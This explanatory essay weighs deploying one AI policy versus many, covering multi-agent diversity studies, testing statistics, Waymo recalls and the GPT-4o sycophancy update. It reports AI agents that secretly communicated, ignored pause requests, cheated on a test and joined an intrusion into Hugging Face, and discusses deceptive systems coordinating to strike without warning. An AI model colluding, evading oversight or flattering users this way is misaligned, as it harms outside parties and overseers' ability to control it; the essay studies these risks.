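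The outer rule affects whether this exception applies. Suppose a task's score is the sum of squared efforts, and the team's reward is the sum of the scores. Two agents on one task earn 2, and one agent on each task also earns 2, so acting differently gains nothing. If the reward is instead the sum of the square roots of the scores, identical agents can earn at most 1.41, while agents on different tasks still earn 2. Differing agents therefore have the clearest advantage when each task rewards concentrated effort and the team's reward favours covering all the tasks. (This is the curvature of a reward for work, and is separate from the curvature of the harm function.)

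Amir and colleagues apply the result to two established games. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, commanders divide troops among battlefields, and only the total at each battlefield matters, so identical commanders can do as well as different ones. In level-based foraging, agents collect food on a grid. If one agent can collect any item alone, four agents that act alike all go to the same item, while four that spread out can collect four.

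The predictions also held for agents that had to learn what to do. Teams of four agents with four tasks learned policies whose gains matched the theory. In a harder simulation, where agents had to move towards goals, the gain was positive only when one agent per goal was enough and the team's reward was the lowest or average score. The theory also predicted which rewards would favour differing agents in a game where two chasers pursue two runners.

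Amir and colleagues then used an algorithm to adjust the reward to maximize the advantage of differing agents. Starting from plain averages, the algorithm found the combination the theory predicts, a convex inner rule and a concave outer one. These experiments show that learning agents can find the advantage where it exists, but not how often it exists in real work, because the researchers built the games' rewards from the same kinds of rule as the theory.

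Agents do not always need different policies to behave differently. When agents with a shared network could observe more about each other, they learned to act differently, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. The two assistants in the workshop could similarly divide the saws by serial number while running one policy. Choosing at random works less well, since two assistants that each toss a coin choose different saws only half the time, and four assistants choosing among four saws cover all of them only 9 per cent of the time (4!/4⁴).

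### How differently do the agents act?

Bettini and colleagues use a measure called System Neural Diversity (SND). It compares what two agents would do if they had the same observation, and averages the difference over all pairs of agents and a chosen set of observations:

SND = average of *W*₂(πᵢ(*o*), πⱼ(*o*)) over all pairs *i*, *j* and all observations *o*.

Here πᵢ(*o*) is the probability distribution of agent *i*'s actions when it observes *o*, and *W*₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. If an action is a push in one dimension, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distance is

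*W*₂ = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²).

Suppose three robots in the same position would push with average forces of 0, 0 and 1, all with the same spread. The distances between the pairs are 0, 1 and 1, so SND is 0.67.

Copies of a conditional policy have an SND of zero, even if they act differently because they are in different places. SND also depends on the chosen observations. A high SND does not mean that the differences are useful or that the agents fail on different inputs.

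Bettini and colleagues also used SND to control diversity. They built each agent's policy from a shared part and an individual part, and scaled the individual part to give the team a chosen SND. They trained simulated football teams of physically identical players against scripted opponents. In five-a-side matches without kicking, teams with controlled diversity scored close to the maximum of 1, while teams whose players had identical policies averaged 0.75. Players with identical policies often all chased the ball, whereas in the diverse teams one player became a goalkeeper.

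When the players could kick, five-a-side teams with no limit on their diversity became extremely varied and failed to learn the game, because their players could not benefit from sharing skills. Teams did best when their players shared most skills and were allowed to differ moderately.

Adding the agent's number to the input does not always give the full benefit of separate policies. In another simulation, four agents started at a crossroads with food at the end of each of four corridors. A shared network that was given the agents' numbers could learn to send them in different directions, but it learned more slowly and received less reward than teams with enforced diversity. One network may therefore be able to represent the right division of labour, but training may not find it.

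### Learning from a disruption

To study recovery, Bettini and colleagues joined a large agent and a small one with a rigid link and had them pass through two gaps in a wall. They compared a team whose agents had separate networks with a team whose agents shared one. Both teams learned to get through while the gaps were wide. After 100 rounds of training, one gap became too narrow for the large agent, and both teams' success fell to about half.

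The team with separate networks gradually learned to send the large agent through the large gap, but the team with a shared network did not. After 700 rounds the narrow gap widened again and both teams recovered. When it narrowed once more after 900 rounds, the success of the team with a shared network fell as before. The team with separate networks was unaffected, having kept the skill while it wasn't needed.

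This is evidence that differing policies can help a team retain a response to a problem it has already met, but not that they protect against a new problem, because the first disruption hurt both teams equally. The team with separate networks also needed further training to recover, and it kept failing during that training. Such failures would be harder to accept if the assistants were controlling real machines than they are in a simulation.

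A shared network that could detect each agent's size might learn the same response. But such cues can mislead when conditions change, as with the snowshoe hares. Bettini and colleagues trained football teams whose players differed in size and speed, always starting them in the same formation. When the researchers changed the starting positions, players with their own policies kept their roles. Players with a shared policy had inferred their roles from where they started, so they now all played the same way.

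### Conventions that clash

Separate training creates a different danger when there are several equally good ways to cooperate. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. They can pass if both keep to their right or if both keep to their left. One developer trains a pair of robots that learn to keep right, and another trains a pair that learn to keep left. Testing each pair separately would reveal no problem, but a robot from one pair and a robot from the other will block each other every time they meet.

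The problem is worse with signals. If robots use three coloured lights to send three messages, there are six possible codes, and two separately trained pairs have a 1 in 6 chance of learning the same one. On average, a robot from one pair will understand one of the other pair's three lights. With ten lights and ten messages, the average is still one, because each light has a 1 in 10 chance of meaning the same thing in both codes.

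Copies of one policy avoid this problem because they share the same conventions. A developer who wants several policies can train them together or fix the conventions beforehand. But if the policies are supposed to check each other, the developer may not want them to share private signals. Nardo's suggestion that different schemers would find it harder to coordinate relies partly on the absence of shared signals, but that absence offers little protection between systems that can write to each other in English.

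### Varied partners in training

A policy that has practised only with its own copies may cooperate badly with people or with other companies' systems. In 2021, DeepMind researchers introduced fictitious co-play, which addressed this by varying a policy's training partners. They first trained several agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved versions from different stages of training. They then trained a new agent with all these saved versions, which included skilled players and beginners with different habits. In a cooperative cooking game, the new agent worked better with people than did agents that had practised only with copies of themselves.

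Varied opponents can help in a similar way. An agent that trains only against its latest version may cycle through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. In 2019 DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II in a league that included older versions of its agents and "exploiters" trained to find their weaknesses. AlphaStar reached a rank above 99.8 per cent of human players on the game's official ladder.

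The football experiments suggest that variety among teammates can help too. Bettini and colleagues took the best diverse team and the best identical team, both of which nearly always beat the scripted opponents, and played them against each other 10,000 times. The teams had not met in training. The diverse team won 50.6 per cent of the matches and had more of the ball. Bettini and colleagues attribute this to its more varied training experience, though its division of roles may also have helped.

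Like the varied searches for programs, fictitious co-play and the AlphaStar league use variety only in training. The developer can still install the single resulting policy at all thousand sites.

### Would near-identical systems cooperate against people?

Cooperation between copies is useful only if they pursue the right goal. Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems will be much alike. He expected systems with similar structures, or even the same weights, to coordinate easily. He also expected them to be aligned or misaligned together, so that people with aligned systems would seldom have to bargain with misaligned ones.

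A commenter objected to the claim about coordination, arguing that people are also built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even systems with the same policy can conflict if their aims differ. For example, two copies of the machinery assistant that are each told to protect "this workshop" may compete for the same repair crew, because "this" refers to a different workshop for each copy.

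Hubinger agreed that AI systems could have such aims, especially if they served different people, but expected them to be much more alike than people are. He thought conflicts between groups of people with aligned assistants would be less dangerous than conflicts with a misaligned system. Another commenter pointed out that similar systems may be able to verify facts about each other more easily. This could help them keep agreements, but it could also make their threats more credible and therefore more tempting to make.

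Copies have one clear advantage in settling conflicts. If their policy includes a rule such as "the lower serial number gets the crew first", each copy can predict that the others will follow it. The same predictability could help misaligned copies act together.

### Would there be a warning?

Hubinger thought that early warnings would be less likely if AI systems all had similar aims and could coordinate. A deceptive system acting alone might strike too soon, because if it waits, its developer might replace it or a rival system might act first. Systems that coordinate can wait until they are likely to succeed, so the first visible sign of deception might be an attack from which people could not recover.

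The commenter who had questioned easy coordination listed several ways a warning could still arise:

- a system could misbehave before it was capable enough to deceive anyone well;
- a deceptive system could make a mistake and get caught;
- a system facing replacement could gamble on a plan that was unlikely to work;
- people could demonstrate the deception in a test;
- another AI system could expose it.

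The commenter thought that similarity between systems would make only the last of these less likely. Hubinger replied that similarity would also make mistakes less likely, because a coordinated attack is harder to bungle, and would reduce the temptation to gamble, because a system's replacement would probably have similar aims.

Another participant compared the situation to a mutiny. Sailors who intend to seize a ship have good reason to keep quiet until enough of them are ready, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent grows gradually. The first commenter agreed that there might be no failed attempt to take over the world before a successful one, but thought lesser deceptions would probably come first, since people deceive each other for money all the time without waiting until they could overthrow a government.

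Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning. Hubinger meant obvious real-world harm from a deployed system, and did not count deception found in a laboratory. The first commenter thought laboratory evidence could also persuade experts. This commenter gave a 90 per cent chance of a warning on the scale of embezzlement, 60 per cent for one involving major damage, and 20 per cent for a failed attempt to take over the world. These estimates were conditional on there being no sudden jump in abilities, and on nobody having solved the problem by the time systems could do such damage.

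### What the Hugging Face intrusion adds

In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had been communicating without permission joined an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, while others refused or showed restraint, according to a summary by Brennan and colleagues. The agents did not all run the same model, so this was not a case of 1,200 copies of one policy making different choices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model and about 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model.

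The other 500 did not all decline to take part. Of the 533 agents active on the agents' message board during the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many of the rest of the 1,200 may not have been active at the right time. These figures fit Hubinger's expectation that similar systems can act together, but they cannot show that similarity was the cause, because the agents were also reading each other's messages and many had been given the same kind of impossible task.

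OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated imperfectly, sometimes getting in each other's way or ignoring requests to pause. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. If so, training that makes agents better partners can also make them cooperate where their developer wants them isolated.

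OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and it counts against the idea that similar systems will give no warning. The agents caused real trouble for an outside company well before they could have escaped all consequences. But they were mainly trying to cheat on a test, and there is no evidence that they were waiting for a chance to take power. Hubinger's argument was about systems that have such long-term aims and can hide them, so the incident does not show whether those systems would reveal themselves early.

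### An ecosystem of competing systems

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Abrahão, Witkowski and Zenil, 2025) sets out the King's College London proposal for an ecosystem of competing AI agents, each partly aligned with different human values. No agent would be allowed to dominate.

Their argument that perfect alignment is impossible draws on the theory of what computers cannot decide. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Similar reasoning shows that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do something harmful. But we can still verify some programs. For example, we can easily be sure that a program that only displays "call a person" will never switch off a breathing machine.

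The argument is also no reason to prefer an ecosystem to a single system. One computer can simulate many interacting programs, so a group of AI systems is a kind of computation too, and its behaviour can be just as impossible to guarantee. The case for the ecosystem therefore needs evidence that its members correct each other.

Abrahão and colleagues tested AI models with what they call change-of-opinion attacks. According to King's College London, they gave the models different roles, such as putting human welfare or the environment first, and tried to push them towards extreme positions on ethically provocative questions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. Open-source models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers think makes an ecosystem more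 resilient.

But an agent that others can easily correct may also be easy to corrupt. Suppose every agent meets one other at random in each round. A sound agent corrects a harmful one with probability *a*, and a harmful agent corrupts a sound one with probability *b*. If *m* is the share of harmful agents, it changes in each round by

(*b* − *a*) × *m*(1 − *m*).

With *a* at 20 per cent and *b* at 30 per cent, harmful agents grow from a tenth of the population to half in about 22 rounds. If all the agents are twice as easy to influence, *a* and *b* both double, and the same growth takes about 11 rounds. Openness makes the population change faster, but whether it improves or gets worse depends on which side is more persuasive. An ecosystem of open agents is safer only if something gives the sound agents an advantage, such as better arguments or support from people.

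The Hugging Face intrusion shows that agents' influence on each other can do harm. OpenAI lists agents' adoption of each other's goals among the patterns of misalignment that contributed to it, and found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that others passed on. Having a second model on the message board did not stop the attack, and some agents running that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. A different model is therefore not automatically a check, though this was not a fair trial of the King's proposal, because the two models came from the same company and nobody had given them opposing values.

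The King's experiment also measured opinions, whereas an ecosystem would have to restrain actions. An agent that wins an argument about the environment may not be able to stop another agent from causing damage, or even notice the damage in time. The requirement that no agent dominate may also be hard to meet, because the most capable systems could gain influence faster than the rest. If they did, somebody would have to limit them, and the ecosystem would depend on the kind of outside control that its supporters hoped to reduce.

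## Testing, watching and repairing one policy or many

A single policy is easier for developers to test before release, watch in use and repair than many different ones. If one copy of a uniform assistant mishandles an alarm, the developer learns something about the copies at the other 999 sites, and one repair will reach them all.

A developer with five policies has five sets of faults to find. Suppose each policy has four faults, and each fault does harm three times on average before anyone notices it. One policy then does harm 12 times on average before the developer has found all its faults, but five policies with no faults in common do harm 60 times. Running each policy at fewer sites doesn't lower this total, because a fault that does harm a fifth as often takes five times as long to notice.

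Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, responded quickly to a fault across a whole fleet. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road it could not cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US vehicle safety regulator. By the end of that day, Waymo had updated the maps and tightened the weather limits for every affected car, although a full remedy was still in development (NHTSA, 2026). The recall covered two generations of Waymo's software, so using both had not protected the fleet from the fault.

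### The rule of three

Suppose a policy handles 3,000 randomly chosen test alarms without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

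Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 trials the bound is 0.1 per cent: a policy that fails more often than that has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. It does not mean that a policy that passes is 95 per cent likely to have a failure rate of 0.1 per cent or less. If a developer tests twenty candidates that each fail 0.1 per cent of the time, on average one will pass all 3,000 trials.

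If the developer divides the 3,000 trials equally among five policies, each gets 600, and the bound on each rises to 0.5 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent for every policy would take 15,000 trials.

The trials still bound the average failure rate of the five policies at 0.1 per cent. If the developer picks a policy at random for each trial, the chance of failure on that trial is the average of the five rates, so the rule of three applies to the average. The bound also holds if each policy gets exactly 600 trials, because unequal rates make a run without failures less likely than equal rates with the same average. The two bounds are compatible because one policy could fail 0.5 per cent of the time while the other four never fail, giving an average of 0.1 per cent.

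The average failure rate is enough if the developer places the policies at random, in the same shares as in the tests, and the harms add up. If each of the thousand sites has ten alarms a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means ten mistakes a day, whichever policies make them. But if one policy makes them all, they happen at the same 200 sites, and each of those sites has a mistake about every 20 days instead of every 100. Workers at those sites have good reason to care about that policy's own failure rate.

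The individual bound also matters if the developer may change the shares later. Installing the worst of these five policies everywhere would raise the number of mistakes from 10 a day to 50, even though no policy had changed. The bound matters too if one bad policy is enough to cause a catastrophe, or if one policy has a special job such as monitoring the others.

### Sites the trials left out

These bounds apply only to the kinds of alarm in the tests. If a share *q* of real alarms comes from a kind of site that the tests left out, the overall failure rate could be as high as

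(1 − *q*) × 0.1% + *q* × 100%.

If *q* is 5 per cent, that comes to 5.1 per cent. More trials at the original kinds of site would reduce only the first term.

Drawing the test alarms at random from real use would help, but would provide little evidence about uncommon settings. If 1 per cent of alarms come from chemical plants, about 30 of the 3,000 trials will take place there. Even if none of those 30 trials fails, the failure rate there could still be nearly 10 per cent.

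For the same reason, evidence about a single policy may not apply everywhere. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of site, and the developer runs 600 trials at each. The table gives the approximate bounds if there are no failures.

| Failure rate to bound | One policy everywhere | Five policies placed at random | Five specialists, each at its own kind of site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all alarms | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
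| Each policy overall | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Each policy at each kind of site where it runs | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the single policy has no advantage over the specialists. Its trials in workshops are evidence about hospitals only if it tends to fail for the same reasons in both. A developer can reasonably assume this for two similar workshops, but would have to justify it for a workshop and a hospital.

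A trial that appears clean may include a failure nobody noticed. If the tester notices a share *d* of failures, the bound on the failure rate after *n* apparently clean trials becomes 3/(*nd*). With *d* at 10 per cent, 3,000 such trials bound the failure rate at 1 per cent. If *d* is zero, they provide no bound.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one.

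Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a wide range of prepared tests and with a small number of users. The results were good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. A larger trial scored in the same way would probably have made the company more confident in the update.

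The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Uniformity therefore spread both the fault and its repair quickly. The rollback could not undo decisions people had already made after talking to the model. If OpenAI had left half its users on the previous version, fewer people would have used the faulty one. But users might have rated the sycophantic model higher, and OpenAI might then have given it to everyone.

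OpenAI also announced plans to let users choose among several default personalities, because no single personality suits everyone. That would make ChatGPT's behaviour more varied, but personalities built on the same model could still share its faults.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had an older feature meant to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way. As with GPT-4o, the fault came from combining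 parts that had each seemed acceptable.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but the fault first appeared in August, so it could not have shown up in those miles. Even a fleet that runs one policy at a time goes through several over the years, and each update makes some of the earlier evidence less relevant.

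The first known incident was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a repair in every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known incident. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October after one media report of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, based on its discussions with Waymo and the number of miles the fleet had driven. One mistake by a human driver would be much weaker evidence of what other drivers do.

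The reported violations came mainly from two cities. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Some of Atlanta's nine may therefore predate the August release and have another cause. Waymo was also carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where its cars had the same defect. Austin was unusually likely to catch violations because all 519 of its school buses had cameras.

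### Did the repair work?

The repair was installed in every affected vehicle, but the violations continued. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four in Austin after the installation was complete, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. In early December the school district had lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in a car park, and two or three further violations followed. A car park is much simpler than a busy road, so good results there would have been weak evidence of how the cars would behave on the streets.

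On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had been adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had reported the repair complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Most of the 24 violations in Austin happened before that report, so NHTSA presumably has evidence of others. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026).

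At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Correcting how the software treats obstructions would not have prevented this. A machinery assistant that calls a person when it is unsure can also act on a wrong answer.

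Counts of violations cannot show how much the repair helped, because they also depend on how many stopped buses the cars met. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for this number for each vehicle, and whether the software approached school buses differently in different places. Waymo's chief safety officer said there were "thousands" of encounters a week across the country. If there were 3,000 a week, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would cause an average of three violations a week, but about one week in twenty would have none.

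An Austin police official pointed out that about 98 per cent of people cited for passing a school bus did not receive a second citation. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because one driver meets far fewer buses than a fleet does. Still, a driver who learns from a citation changes only their own behaviour. Waymo's cars could all repeat a mistake until the company corrected it, but a successful correction would improve every car.

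The recall supports uniformity because incidents in two cities led to a repair in all five. It also shows that installing a repair everywhere is much easier than establishing that it works everywhere.

### Releasing a policy in stages

In a staged release, the developer installs a new policy at a small share of sites, leaves the old one at the rest, and extends the new one only if it does well, so the deployment is mixed for a while. Suppose a new machinery assistant mishandles 1 alarm in 500. At ten sites with ten alarms a day each, it handles 1,500 alarms in 15 days. By the rule of three, it has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in that time, and on average it makes three. At all thousand sites, it would average 20 mistakes a day.

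Much of the benefit of a small first release comes from limiting mistakes while the developer reacts. If the developer could notice the first mistake and withdraw the policy instantly, even a full release would cause only that one mistake. If withdrawal takes five days, a full release causes about 100 more mistakes, while a release to ten sites causes about one more.

A fault that affects 1 alarm in 100,000 has only a 1.5 per cent chance of appearing during those 15 days, though at a thousand sites it would cause a mistake every ten days. A shared event with a 1 per cent chance per year has about a 0.04 per cent chance of occurring in that time. Slow harms can also escape notice, for instance if staff gradually stop checking machines because the assistant seems reliable. If all ten sites are workshops, the developer learns nothing about hospitals, so the first group should include every kind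 of site.

Some faults appear only when a policy is widespread. An attacker may not bother with an assistant that runs at ten sites, and ten trading agents that make the same mistake may be too few to move a market.

Waymo's faulty software had a release date of 20 August, but the company did not deploy it broadly until mid-September. The first known incident came after that, so either the weeks of more limited use produced no such incident or nobody identified one.

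Installing updates in stages also delays repairs. Waymo installed its school-bus repair over 12 days, and the last of the 12 citations was for an incident on 14 November, nine days after installation began. If the repair spread at an even pace, the average car waited six days for it. Installing it everywhere at once would have avoided that wait, but a repaired policy is a new policy and may contain a worse fault.

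### Keeping a policy in reserve

OpenAI could withdraw its update within days because it had a working earlier version. A previous version is usually the easiest reserve to keep, and the developer already has evidence of how it behaves in real use. But the previous version may share a fault with its successor, since even separately built versions often fail together. A reserve developed by other methods may be less likely to share the fault, but the developer will have to test it from the beginning.

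A developer without a suitable reserve policy can limit what the system does. NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy for a fault that could lead cars into closed construction zones. In November 2026, after California barred its cars from freeways, Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). A tested second policy without the fault might have kept some of that service running.

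Such limits also depend on the developer's willingness to lose business. An Austin school district official told CBS News that Waymo had refused the district's request to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

A reserve needs regular testing, because sensors, machines and sites change while it is in storage. Giving it the same 3,000 trials as the main policy doubles the cost of testing, and each important change may require another round. The developer could instead keep the reserve in use at 50 of the thousand sites, where it would handle 182,500 alarms a year. If it fails on 0.2 per cent of alarms and the main policy on 0.1 per cent, those sites would have about 183 more mistakes a year than under the main policy.

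Suppose a fault raises the main policy's failure rate to 5 per cent, or 500 mistakes a day, and takes ten days to repair. Without a reserve, there will be 5,000 mistakes. If the developer switches every site to the reserve after one day, there will be about 680 (500 on the first day and 20 on each of the next nine). This prevents about 4,300 mistakes, so keeping the reserve in use is worthwhile if such a fault occurs more often than about once every 24 years. If there is an even chance that the reserve has the same fault, the break-even rate is about once every 12 years.

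Staff can also send the reserve the same alarms as the main policy and record what it would have done, without letting it act. This causes no extra mistakes, and staff can examine any case where the two disagree. It cannot show what would have happened if the reserve had acted, such as whether a machine would have restarted safely.

A mixed deployment already has policies in daily use that can replace one another. If one of five generalists develops a fault, the developer can move its 200 sites to the other four. Specialists are much less useful as reserves, because even a thoroughly tested policy that does well in hospitals may be wrong for a workshop.

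## How a developer's choice differs from natural selection

A developer can move 200 sites from a faulty policy to sound ones because somebody notices the fault and decides what to do about it. Nobody makes such decisions in a meadow or a pond. It is tempting all the same to argue from the variety in nature to varied AI systems. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection keeps varied types of organism in varied environments.
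2. It does so because variety helps the population.
3. AI systems also work in varied environments.
4. Developers should therefore deploy varied policies.

Natural selection keeps several types in some varied environments. In others, it produces one generalist or one flexible type that responds to a cue. Specialists may fail to coexist there if all survivors compete in a single pool.

The claim that variety helps the population is even weaker. Dormant seeds may protect a plant's descendants from drought, but variety can also persist for reasons unrelated to the population's benefit. In the hawk-dove model of animal conflict, aggressive "hawks" persist alongside peaceful "doves" because an individual gains from aggression when few others are aggressive. Harmful mutations persist because errors in copying DNA keep producing them.

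AI systems do work in varied environments, but a developer can often tell a system where it is running, so one conditional policy may be enough. Even if all three claims were true, the recommendation would not follow, because developers do not have the same means or aim as natural selection.

### What a developer can do that natural selection cannot

Natural selection can spread only types that already exist. If the environment changes after a type has died out, the population has to wait for a mutation to bring it back, so a type that is useless today can be valuable later. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao quantify this with the same kind of model as for the copies that send or withhold a document. The share of generations that reward one action rises from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 already takes that action 60 per cent of the time, while the rest take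 it 40 per cent.

Selection alone then takes about 145 generations on average to remove 99 per cent of the lost growth. If the better-adapted type starts ten times rarer, this takes roughly 28 generations longer (ln 10 divided by 0.081, the type's advantage in log growth). If the type is missing, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation.

The wait falls to 22 generations if individuals also close a tenth of the gap in each generation by learning, and pass on what they learned. Lo and Zhao call this Lamarckian evolution, after the old theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired. They call the process agent-directed evolution if individuals also generate altered versions of themselves and keep the best one before learning. With one altered version per generation, the wait is about 6 generations. Both processes work even if nobody starts with the right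 behaviour.

A developer who can retrain a policy has much less reason to keep an inferior one running in case conditions change. Useful variety is also easier to produce by design. Mutation produces differences at random, whereas a developer can deliberately build one assistant around a camera and another around a microphone so that they fail on different inputs.

Copying is more exact in software than in nature. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical paper on whether AI evolves by natural selection, cites an error rate of at most about one per ten billion base pairs when cells copy DNA. At that rate, a genome of three billion pairs gains a mutation about once every three times it is copied. A developer can compare each copy of a policy with the original and delete any that differ.

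A uniform deployment can therefore stay uniform for as long as the developer likes, and all thousand sites receive every hidden flaw unchanged. The developer still needs variety, but has to add it deliberately. Exact copying also makes a mixture easier to run, because copying five finished policies to 200 sites each is no harder than copying one to a thousand.

Developers can also test variants before release, whereas a new kind of seed is tested by growing. Imagine ten candidate assistants, nine of which mishandle 2 per cent of alarms and one of which mishandles 0.1 per cent. Trying each at 100 sites with ten alarms a day would cause about 181 mistakes on the first day, while testing all ten on recorded alarms would cause none at those sites. Developers therefore seldom need to deploy alternatives to explore them, except to find faults that appear only in real use.

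A developer can store a rejected policy with little effort beyond keeping it tested, whereas a plant loses a season's growth from seeds that stay dormant. If there is time to switch, the developer can keep policies in reserve instead of deploying a variety of them.

Many animals choose their habitat, but a developer can refuse to serve an environment. If the developer sells the assistant only to the 600 workshops, the always-stop policy is right for every customer and there is no reason for variety. The 400 hospitals then have to manage without an assistant or buy another one that may be worse.

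The most important difference is the aim. A lineage succeeds by leaving descendants, whereas a developer can fix the number of copies and judge them only by how many people they hurt. Shared risks are therefore a concern for both, but, as the 80 to 20 division showed, the amount of hedging that is best for a lineage does not carry over to a developer.

### How Darwinian is the development of AI?

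These differences would matter less if natural selection were already shaping AI through its developers. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI. As Boudry and Friederich present his argument, AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. There are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones.

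Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, such as between relatives or individuals who can return favours. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to exist between advanced AI systems and people, so he expects selfish and power-seeking systems to prevail.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, such as how faithfully features pass from parent to offspring. AI development differs from standard Darwinian evolution in many of these respects. Companies take ideas from each other, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers redesign large parts of a system at once, while evolution mostly makes small changes. Above all, people with some foresight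 influence which variants exist and decide which to keep.

Boudry and Friederich compare a developer's choice of AI systems to domestication, in which people control an animal's reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, yet breeders have made many breeds meek by preventing aggressive dogs from having puppies. They have also bred dogs to fight, so domestication doesn't guarantee safety. An army could likewise select AI systems for how well they kill. In Boudry and Friederich's view, Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but then predicts traits we should expect only from blind selection.

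The comparison with dogs also applies to variety. A breeder can keep one breed or several, depending on how many kinds of work the dogs are wanted for. The breeder cannot work out that number by studying wild populations.

One objection is that an AI system might work out what people are selecting for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a motive to pretend must already be somewhat selfish, so pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would also require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They acknowledge that AI deception could be catastrophic even if natural selection didn't cause it. This point matters more to a developer, because a policy that acquired hidden aims in training would be just as dangerous at a thousand sites wherever those aims came from.

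Domestication ends when animals go feral and breed without human control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power. But they doubt that selection among very intelligent systems would be blind even then, because such systems could plan their own successors.

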